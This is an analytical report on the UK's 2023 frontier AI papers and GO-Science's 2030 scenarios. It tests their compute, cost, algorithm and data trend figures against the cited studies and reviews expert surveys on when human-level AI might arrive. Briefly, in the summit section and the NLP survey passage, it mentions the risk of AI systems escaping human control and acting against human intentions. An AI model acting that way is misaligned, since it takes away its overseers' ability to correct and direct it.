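# How the UK's 2023 frontier AI papers and their 2030 scenarios handled uncertainty

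## The papers, their authors and their purpose

In late October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI models could do, how they might improve and what harm they might cause. Two annexes came out with it. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote Annex A, which set out five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. GO-Science advises ministers on science and runs the government's foresight work. Annex B was a short assessment of security risks up to 2025. A third annex, with a much fuller version of the five scenarios, appeared in April 2025, and GO-Science published a revised set in June 2026.

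According to the papers, even the builders of frontier AI could not predict its next steps with certainty. The papers use several quite different methods to describe its future, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to check some of the results.

### The summit and the documents

The UK government produced the papers for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for the public and participants, listed the expected guests as governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The government billed the event as the first global summit on the subject. The summit's aims are clearest in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government press release that accompanied the papers and a speech by Rishi Sunak. Ministers wanted a shared understanding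 of emerging risks that could inform how nations managed them. The agenda centred on misuse by people outside government, such as cyberattacks or bioweapon design, and on loss of control over AI systems that act against human intentions. Election disruption, bias, crime and online safety were secondary.

The main paper, *Frontier AI*, came from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its publication page is dated 25 October 2023, but the date in the press release is "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day of the speech. The press release probably went online the evening before. The government also published two annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI* (Annex A) and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* (Annex B).

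The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) stated twice in Annex A that its fuller report on the scenarios would follow "shortly". That report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is Annex C. Its cover is dated January 2024, but the government didn't add it to the publication page until 28 April 2025, eighteen months after the summit papers and after a change of government. The page's change log doesn't include a reason for the delay. The online copy of Annex A, which has the same "updated" date, still describes the fuller report as forthcoming.

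*AI Scenarios 2030*, the revised set that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in 2026, gives inconsistent dates for the original scenarios. In its foreword, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that GO-Science developed them in 2023 and published them in April 2025. An annex comparing the two sets has "April 2025 report" in its heading and "Jan. 2024 report" in its table, and the PDF edition's contents list has "April 2024 report". The annex's two dates are consistent if GO-Science finished the text in January 2024 and published it in April 2025. April 2024 matches neither event and looks like a mistake.

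| Document | Issuer | Published | Looks ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | DSIT | October 2023 | Mostly "the next few years" |
| Annex A | GO-Science | October 2023 | 2030 |
| Annex B | UK government | October 2023 | 2025 |
| Annex C | GO-Science | April 2025 (cover: January 2024) | 2030 |
| 2026 scenarios report | GO-Science, with DSIT and the AI Security Institute | 15 June 2026 | 2030, with outlooks to 2040 |

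The delay matters for judging how people received the scenarios. Delegates and journalists in 2023 had only the short versions in Annex A and a single paragraph on the method. People who first read the full report in 2025 were reading evidence from the autumn of 2023, and GO-Science had warned in Annex C that parts of the scenarios might "soon become dated".

### Who stood behind the papers

The government published these documents but did not present them as its policy. Annex A has "Not a statement of government policy" under its title, and the discussion paper and the 2026 scenarios report have similar disclaimers. Separately from these disclaimers, GO-Science wrote the scenarios in Annex C "policy off", meaning that it left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could test policies against them.

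Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. Their opinions varied widely. Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had become one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI, while Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a prominent critic of inflated claims about it. DSIT stated in the acknowledgements that the paper did not represent the panel's views and that its members "only provided comments for consideration", so their names are not evidence that any of them agreed with a particular sentence. On the publication page, where most visitors would start, the government mentioned the review and called the reviewers "leading minds" but left out this disclaimer.

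For Annex A, GO-Science drew on desk research and on conversations with over 50 experts between April and September 2023, and thanked them for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". Annexes A and C together drew on over 70 experts. The contributors listed for Annex A include Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM, and seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. This is a good group for finding out what well-informed people thought, but not for judging the balance of expert opinion. GO-Science recognised part of this problem, noting that many of the experts who said human-level AI was imminent had a commercial interest in the claim, and that independent researchers generally could not inspect the companies' models. It also warned that many of its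 references were preprints, which had not yet gone through journal review.

Annex B is harder for outsiders to assess because it doesn't name its authors or give references for individual claims, whereas the discussion paper has more than 270 footnotes. Annex B draws on intelligence assessments, research, expert insight and open sources. It looks ahead only to 2025 because AI was moving fast, had very broad uses and lacked agreed measures of performance, and it leaves out military risks.

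The discussion paper's purpose also shaped its content. DSIT wrote that the UK government believed more research into AI risk was needed and that the paper would explain why. The paper acknowledged significant uncertainty, and that some experts thought some of the risks overstated, but said it "focuses on evidence for risks and concludes that doing further research is necessary". Uncertainty alone largely supports that modest conclusion, and near the end DSIT called for research into these risks "regardless of likelihood". Because DSIT selected evidence for danger, the amount of it in the paper is not a measure of how probable the danger is. DSIT also wanted more than research, and wrote that it discussed risks "in order to galvanize action to mitigate them". The paper reported dissent at many points, and DSIT called it the start of a conversation.

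### Frontier AI and how developers build it

The papers define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 this mainly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Because the definition depends on which models are most advanced at the time, a claim about frontier AI in 2030 is about the leading models of 2030, which may not be language models. The definition excludes narrow systems, which do one kind of task, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, although the summit's scope included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

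The papers do not apply the definition consistently. GO-Science wrote in Annex A that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", even though the most advanced models of the day meet it automatically. Annex B is about generative AI, meaning systems that create new content, a category that includes many models well behind the frontier.

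A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. The predictions are random at first and become very good over millions or billions of documents. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, to specialise it or to make it behave as they want. Pre-training used the vast majority of the computing in 2023 and produced most of the core capabilities. Developers specify a learning process rather than writing those capabilities by hand, and then find out what the process has produced. This is a large part of why the future of such models is hard to foresee.

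"Compute" in this context means the number of computing operations that go into training or running a model. For training, doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text roughly doubles it. Researchers have found that a model's error at next-word prediction falls smoothly as compute and data grow, and the fitted curve is known as a scaling law. In a simple form, where data grows in step with compute, it is

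$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L$ is the error, $L_{\infty}$ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to past training runs. Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the removable error, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Returns are steady but expensive, which helps explain why developers kept multiplying their spending.

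The curve predicts only a model's error at next-word prediction. Lower error tends to go with better average performance on useful tasks, but DSIT was clear that nobody could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model would gain. Extrapolation, which means extending a trend beyond the period or scale in which it was measured, is a separate difficulty. A scaling law fitted to existing models summarises observations, but applying it to a model a hundred times larger assumes that the same relationship continues to hold. Projecting spending requires the same assumption, as when DSIT, in a footnote, extended a threefold yearly rise in spending on compute for another seven years.

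In Annex A, GO-Science defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine-driven capability to reach human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. It added that experts defined AGI differently, so people would probably dispute whether any given system qualified, and it preferred to discuss particular capabilities. DSIT mostly wrote about other thresholds, such as "human-level machine intelligence" and agents that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. An agent here is an AI system that takes long sequences of actions towards a goal without human involvement. Because these thresholds differ, a predicted date for one does not necessarily apply to another.

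### Forecasts, ranges and scenarios

A forecast is a claim that events can test, such as a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. A single forecast like this is hard to prove wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Given many such forecasts, a reader can check whether about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance happened.

GO-Science reported that the experts it spoke to gave dates for a first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. This range shows how much those experts disagreed, but not how probable the dates in the middle are. A statistician's 90% interval, by contrast, should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the method is sound.

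A scenario is a story about one plausible future, written so that people can test plans against it. GO-Science wrote in Annex A that "Scenarios are not predictions", and in the 2026 report it contrasted them with linear forecasts, which carry today's expectations forward. A scenario with no probability attached cannot be miscalibrated, but it can be implausible or useless for planning, and a set of scenarios can miss what actually happens.

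The papers of October 2023 discussed the future in four ways. DSIT relied heavily on measured trends, such as the 55-million-fold growth in training compute over a decade, and argued from them that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. Both DSIT and GO-Science reported expert forecasts, mainly survey estimates of when machines might match human ability. All three papers used probability terms such as "highly likely" and "almost certain". Both annexes include the probability yardstick, a scale from UK intelligence assessment that ties such terms to percentages, with "likely" meaning 55–75%. GO-Science also wrote alternative scenarios for 2030, ranging from a world in which AI disappoints its investors to one in which a company launches a system it calls an AGI.

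## Measured trends in compute, data and algorithms

In the discussion paper, the UK government rested its case for continued rapid progress largely on five growth figures for the inputs to AI:

- Over the past decade, the compute used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million.
- Spending on compute for frontier models was growing by roughly 200% a year, which means that it tripled annually.
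- The cost of a fixed amount of AI computing was falling by about 30% a year.
- Better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for key results each year.
- The amount of training data was growing by over 50% a year.

None of these figures has a range, though most of the studies behind them included ranges, some very wide. Two of the studies also included warnings about extending the trends into the future.

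### What the original studies found

Most of the figures come originally from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitted trend lines to the results. Between 2010 and 2022, compute for ordinary milestone systems doubled every 5.7 months (range 4.3 to 9.0). They also picked out 16 unusually large systems from late 2015 onwards, for which the doubling time was 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1).

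Of the systems in the data, the large ones are closest to what the discussion paper called frontier AI, so the slower rate is arguably the relevant one. But Sevilla and colleagues chose which systems counted as large by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. They were not confident in the split, and wrote that the apparent slowdown might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before.

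The spending figure matches Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), in which Ben Cottier combined compute estimates with chip prices to estimate the cost of 124 training runs. Costs grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 3.6. For the largest systems, the factor was only about 1.6, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.5. Cottier concluded that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing significantly more slowly than that of milestone systems as a whole.

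DSIT left out this second, slower rate. It cited Cottier's cost report elsewhere, but its footnote on the spending rate cites only Sevilla and colleagues, who measured compute, not spending. A reader who followed that footnote would not have found the slower rate, or Cottier's warnings that true costs could be several times larger or smaller and that the growth rates should be treated with caution, "especially when extrapolated into the future".

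The hardware figure is less of a problem. Epoch AI's cost report assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, which makes a fixed amount of computing about 24% cheaper each year. DSIT's footnote puts the fall at "about 30% per year, halving every 2 to 3 years". A 30% yearly fall would halve the cost in just under two years, so the two figures in the footnote are slightly inconsistent.

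The uncertainty is much larger for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over a decade, better algorithms would cut compute needs about 28-fold at the slow end of that interval and about a billion-fold at the fast end.

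A halving each year is a reasonable middle value for these two studies. But both are about image recognition, and the discussion paper was mostly about language models. For language models, DSIT relied on "a forthcoming analysis by Epoch", which readers could not check in October 2023.

The data figure, which DSIT applied to training data in general, comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) and holds only for text. Language datasets doubled every 15.8 months (11.2 to 20.9 months), or grew about 69% a year. Image datasets grew by perhaps 18% to 31% a year, and their historical trend had broken down in the previous four years.

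Converting everything to yearly multiples makes the figures easier to compare:

| Trend | Discussion paper | Cited study | Range in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, ordinary milestone systems | ×5.9 (implied by 55 million in ten years) | ×4.3 | ×2.5 to ×6.9 |
| Training compute, largest systems | No separate figure | ×2.3 | ×1.6 to ×2.9 |
| Cost of a training run, all systems | ×3 | ×3.1 | ×2.3 to ×3.6 |
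| Cost of a training run, largest systems | No separate figure | ×1.6 | ×1.3 to ×2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, images | ×2 | ×1.7 and ×2.5 | ×1.4 to ×8 for the second |
| Text used in training | Over ×1.5 | ×1.7 | ×1.5 to ×2.1 |

### Two checks on the arithmetic

Three of the discussion paper's figures should fit together. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computing that each pound buys. If spending triples each year and computing gets 30% cheaper, compute grows by 3/0.7, or about 4.3 times a year. Over ten years that gives

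$$\left(\frac{3}{0.7}\right)^{10} \approx 2.1\ \text{million}$$

which is about 26 times smaller than 55 million. At 4.3 times a year, growth of 55 million takes a little over twelve years. To get there in ten, compute has to grow by about 5.9 times a year.

Sevilla and colleagues' central estimate for ordinary milestone systems is also 4.3, so the 55 million figure is the outlier. DSIT did not say which systems it compared. My best guess is that it compared two individual models, an early cheap one and one of the largest of 2023, since the text describes a change from systems costing "a few pounds" to ones costing "many millions of pounds".

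Spending that triples every year for ten years grows by a factor of only about 59,000, enough to turn a few pounds into a few hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same research, gives a similarly large figure, growth by a factor of 10 billion since 2010.

An accurate comparison of two extreme models can still be a poor guide to the trend. Seven more years of growth at 4.3 times a year would multiply compute by about 27,000, or by about 260,000 at 5.9 times a year.

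In a footnote on future costs, DSIT took a reported $50 million for the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, tripled it every year for seven years, and got $150 billion for one training run. But $50 million × 3⁷ is about $109 billion. The discrepancy probably comes from rounding, since the approximate growth rate at the top of Epoch's cost report is half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.16, which gives $158 billion. In the main text, DSIT uses the same calculation to support its statement that developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds". At about $1.20 to the pound, $109 billion was roughly £90 billion and $150 billion was about £125 billion, so neither figure justifies the plural "hundreds".

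This slip matters much less than the choice of growth rate. Starting from the same $50 million and using the rates in Epoch AI's cost report gives:

| Growth rate used | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | $19 billion | $135 billion | $416 billion |
| Largest systems only | $0.25 billion | $1.3 billion | $32 billion |

GPT-4 was one of the largest systems, which was a reason to use the second row, where even the high end is less than a third of DSIT's corrected figure. But Cottier pointed out that the largest systems can't keep growing more slowly than the others, because the others would soon overtake them. His best guess, which he described as partly intuitive, still used the slower rate. He estimated that the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Extending the faster trend gave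 2032. The discussion paper gave one number and didn't mention that Cottier, its main source, favoured a much slower growth rate.

### From next-word error to particular abilities

Growth in inputs matters only if it makes models more capable. The discussion paper was more careful about this link, and it distinguished three things that people often confuse.

A model's error at guessing the next word is the most predictable measure of its performance. DSIT wrote that the scaling laws for this error had held over many orders of magnitude of compute and data, and that it was uncertain how long they would continue to hold. Average scores across many tasks are somewhat less predictable. For these, DSIT used a chart from David Owen's *Extrapolating performance in language modeling benchmarks* (2023), which shows scores rising with training compute on two broad collections of test questions, BIG-Bench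 and MMLU. Particular abilities are the least predictable. Developers had repeatedly found unexpected abilities in new models, often only after release.

Averages are easier to predict partly because surprises cancel out. If a model improves suddenly at one task in fifty, the average hardly moves. But that task may be the one that matters for safety, such as finding security flaws in software.

Researchers disagreed about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones did far better, with little sign of improvement in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, if an answer has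 ten parts and earns a mark only when all ten are right, a model that gets each part right with independent probability $p$ has a $p^{10}$ chance of earning the mark. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill can look like a jump.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smoother measure could give earlier warning of at least some abilities. But the jump still matters, because the all-or-nothing score may be the better guide to when a model becomes useful or dangerous. Someone who needs working code, for example, needs all of it to work. To forecast that point, a researcher would need to know in advance which ability to measure and how much underlying skill it requires.

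DSIT handled this well. It described the sudden improvements, noted that their interpretation was contested, and treated specific new abilities as unpredictable "in any case", which is true under either interpretation. The only imbalance is that the paper reproduced a chart from Wei and colleagues but cited their critics in a footnote.

### The limits after 2030

DSIT gave two reasons to expect continued progress over the next few years. The first was that algorithms, spending, hardware and improvements made after initial training could each drive progress, so trouble with one was unlikely to stop it. The second, stated without a hedge, was that investment "will continue to grow rapidly".

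One of the two references for the investment claim is a 2022 projection by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They projected how training compute would grow if past trends continued for a while and then slowed to the long-run pace of improvement in computer chips. They considered three cases, in which the fast growth lasted about 8, 12 or 18 more years, and gave these weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. They presented "projections, not predictions" and explicitly did not forecast spending, so their work is weak support for a claim about investment. It does fit DSIT's view that the pace would be hard to sustain after 2030.

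On that view, developers would need enormous sums for a single training run and high-quality data beyond what was readily available on the internet. DSIT added that better algorithms might reduce the need for compute, so that compute would not be the limit. The ranges above show how uncertain this was. Over seven years, the interval in Erdil and Besiroglu implies a saving of between tenfold and about two million-fold.

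DSIT's discussion paper cited Villalobos and colleagues for a difficulty with high-quality data after 2030, but did not mention their earlier date for high-quality text. They estimated that developers would use it up in about 2024, and wrote that this would "almost surely" happen before 2027 if trends continued. Their dates from 2030 onwards were for images and for lower-quality text such as social media posts.

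DSIT's later date was closer to the researchers' revised view. In a 2024 revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues projected that models would use roughly all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Epoch AI attributed the change to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections such as books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times larger. Developers could also reuse the same text several times without much loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

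The original 90% interval for high-quality text had ended in 2025, so the new median lay well outside it. The interval allowed for uncertainty about growth rates and quantities, but not for the possibility that the researchers were wrong about which text counted as high quality. They had, however, listed better filtering and more efficient data use among the things that could prove them wrong.

The revision by Villalobos and colleagues also raised the estimated growth rate of datasets for large language models, to a factor of about 2.4 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). DSIT's "over 50%" is consistent with this, but few readers would take it to mean 140%.

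### How the trends have run since 2023

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The fivefold rate is close to both rates implied by the discussion paper, which are 4.3 based on its spending and hardware figures and 5.9 based on its figure of 55 million.

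The hardware figure has also held up well. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed amount of computing has become about 33% cheaper each year. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips replaced the previous one. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to the same dashboard. Multiplying this by the 1.49 gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, which is consistent with the growth in compute.

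Other estimates of cost growth are lower. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs grew two to three times a year over eight years, and another Epoch AI page gives 2.4 times a year for large models. The estimates probably differ because they cover different models and years. The gap matters in a long projection, because after seven years $50 million becomes $23 billion at 2.4 times a year and over $320 billion at 3.5.

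Still, the slow path for the largest systems looks wrong so far. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that the compute for Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, cost $500 million. Costs roughly tripled each year between those two models, as DSIT assumed. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and most of the large models released between them cost no more than GPT-4. But the later fitted growth rates are also far above 1.6 times a year. Cottier forecast the level of spending more accurately than its growth. His best guess for the most expensive run of 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, and Grok 4's cost is well inside that interval.

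The compute projection by Besiroglu and colleagues was too low. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. It now estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than three times the top of that range. Even a careful source's interval can therefore be wrong, but including the intervals would have given DSIT's readers a fairer idea of how little could be concluded from the data.

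It is harder to tell whether the largest runs have kept growing since mid-2025. Grok 4's training run is still the largest known in Epoch AI's summary. If the cost of the largest runs had kept tripling each year from GPT-4's $50 million, a single run would cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion by December 2026, depending on when in 2023 the count starts. No run in Epoch's public cost table is near that. Such runs may still exist, because Epoch says the developers of several models have published too little for it to estimate their compute directly.

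Developers may also be using their compute differently. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes leading companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a big run. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Total spending has not stalled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. The size of the largest single run, which DSIT used as its main measure, now covers less of how companies use compute.

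Research since 2023 suggests that DSIT's twofold figure for algorithms was too low, and perhaps too simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. A more direct method, based on finding newer models that match older ones with less compute, gave about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total algorithmic gain of only about eightfold for small models, compared with an older type of network. An earlier estimate had put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold. Including innovations that help large models far more than small ones raised the total to about 3,360-fold, which closed much of the gap. If so, algorithmic progress has no single yearly rate, and part of what looks like better algorithms depends on having more compute. That weakens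 DSIT's argument that each input could sustain progress if another ran into trouble.

The biggest change has been in what models can do. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that work through a problem step by step before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Training compute showed no matching acceleration, so even an exact forecast of compute in 2023 would not have predicted the change. DSIT had identified improvements made after initial training as a separate and cheap source of progress. This has been the most useful part of its account of the inputs, although it did not quantify those improvements.

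By late 2026, the nearest limits on growth in training compute appear to be the length of training runs and the supply of chips, which differ somewhat from the two limits DSIT stressed. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). They could then use more chips, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, and it cannot outpace chip supply indefinitely. Leading companies have kept up this growth so far by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which Epoch AI expects to become harder within a few years.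 DSIT did mention chip shortages, in a footnote, as a possible near-term delay to expansion.

### Task length in the 2026 scenarios report

When GO-Science revised its scenarios in 2026, it used a measure of what models can do rather than of what goes into them. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. GO-Science reported that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

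That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Like the 55 million, it compares two endpoints, and GO-Science gave no interval for either. The growth rate here is fairly robust to errors in the endpoints. The doubling time would be about 3.5 months if the true figure for February 2026 was 6 hours, and about 2.7 months if it was 24 hours.

GO-Science put its caveats beside the number, writing that the measure was specific to certain tasks, reflected only partial reliability, and did "not imply equivalent autonomy across real world domains". A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody will check, and in software a computer can often test whether the answer is right. There is also recent evidence that strong test results don't reliably carry over to ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them,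 including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

GO-Science was less careful when it added that there were "early signs" the figure could rise to weeks, because it gave no date and didn't state how reliable the models would be on tasks of that length. At the recent pace, the measure would pass a 40-hour working week about five months after February 2026. Even so, the passage gives the success rate, the type of task and the main reason for doubt within two sentences of the headline number, whereas a policymaker reading the discussion paper would have had to open the cited studies to find such details about its growth figures.

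## Expert surveys and forecasts of human-level AI

A trend in compute or task length can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows how much of either it would take. The October 2023 papers relied on opinion for dates. The UK government wrote in its discussion paper that, in some surveys, the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at more than 10%, though it added that these surveys had their critics. It also wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, and did not agree that it was a concern.

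The claim about 2035 is roughly right. The claim about twenty years is probably right, but the evidence DSIT cited does not establish it. The word "other" is misleading.

### A 10% chance by 2035

DSIT's footnote lists three surveys of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 2016 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey that asked a new sample about a lower threshold, at which machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used the 2016 definition again.

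Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through them, which gives person $i$'s probability that human-level AI arrives by year $t$. Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts then averaged the curves of all $n$ people:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

This average can be far from the median respondent's view. If three people give 2%, 5% and 50% for 2035, the average is 19% and the median is 5%. Two numbers define each person's curve, and Zhang and colleagues came closer to a typical respondent by taking the median of each number across the group. They also reanalysed the 2016 answers the same way.

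| Sample | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged curve | 2025 | 2061 | Not given |
| 2016, median curve | 2032 | 2058 | 14.1% |
| 2019, new respondents, median curve | 2034 | 2060 | 10.8% |
| 2019, people recontacted from 2016, median curve | 2042 | 2076 | 4.2% |
| 2022, averaged curve | Not given | 2059 | Not given |

DSIT's claim holds by some margin for the 2016 sample, but only just for the new respondents of 2019. It fails for the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted, though that group is small and answered the more demanding question. AI Impacts' summary has no figure for 2035, but its averaged curve very likely passes 10% by then, since the similar curve from 2016 took only nine years to reach 10%.

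The wording of the question matters more than the type of average. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is logically very close to asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply. The 50% date was 122 years away with the occupations wording and 45 years away with the tasks wording. The 10% date for occupations was 20 years away, in 2036, so DSIT's claim would have been narrowly false with this wording. AI Impacts left the automation question out of its 2022 headline figure and warned that this probably made the figure too early.

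Answers also depend on whether researchers ask for years or for probabilities. In the recontacted group, people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 10%. These subgroups had only 27 and 22 members, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their prediction questions.

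The footnote also has some small errors in its sample sizes. DSIT gave 406 respondents for the 2016 survey, but 352 people replied (21%), and the 406 comes from a separate demographic comparison. For the 2019 survey, DSIT listed a sample of 296 with a response rate of 20%. That rate is based on 524 replies, 214 of which had no answers to the forecasting questions. The 296 usable replies are about 11% of the 2,652 people contacted. AI Impacts reported 738 replies, not the 734 in the footnote.

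DSIT added that neither of the two earlier surveys had found significant response bias. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower scores on a common measure of research influence, but they did not consider the bias concerning. These are minor points, but a result of 10.8% leaves little room for error when the threshold is 10%.

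### The researchers who expected it later

For the claim about twenty years, DSIT cited *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI. They were not asked when AGI would arrive.

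Most of the NLP researchers surveyed saw AGI as a priority, but many did not. About a third (36%) thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The result closest to DSIT's claim is that only 17% thought existing methods, scaled up, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Someone who doubted this about existing methods could still expect AGI soon through new ones. The results come from 327 people, about 5% of the target group, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

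DSIT's other reference was an article by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is imminent. One researcher's article is weak evidence of what most researchers think.

DSIT's own footnote on the 2035 claim contained better evidence. On the median curve for the new respondents in 2019, the chance of human-level AI was about 23% by 2043, twenty years from 2023, and didn't reach 50% until 2060. Most of these researchers therefore probably did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, even though the typical respondent gave it more than a 10% chance by 2035. DSIT's two claims can both be true of the same people, but the word "other" suggests two camps, one that took early arrival seriously and a larger one that dismissed it. It would have been clearer to write that the typical respondent in 2019 gave about a one in nine chance by 2035, one in four by 2045 and even odds by 2060.

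### The range of dates in Annex A

In Annex A, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. Its own experts' estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In an endnote, GO-Science explained that this was not a large survey and that it did not claim the sample was representative.

The survey range understates how much people disagreed, because each end is a middle figure for a whole group. In the 2016 survey alone, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% date of 2046, 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 2090, 74 years away. The gap between them is 44 years, compared with a range of 28 years in Annex A.

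The early end of the range matches *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. The sample was unusual in that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The AGI groups also gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019).

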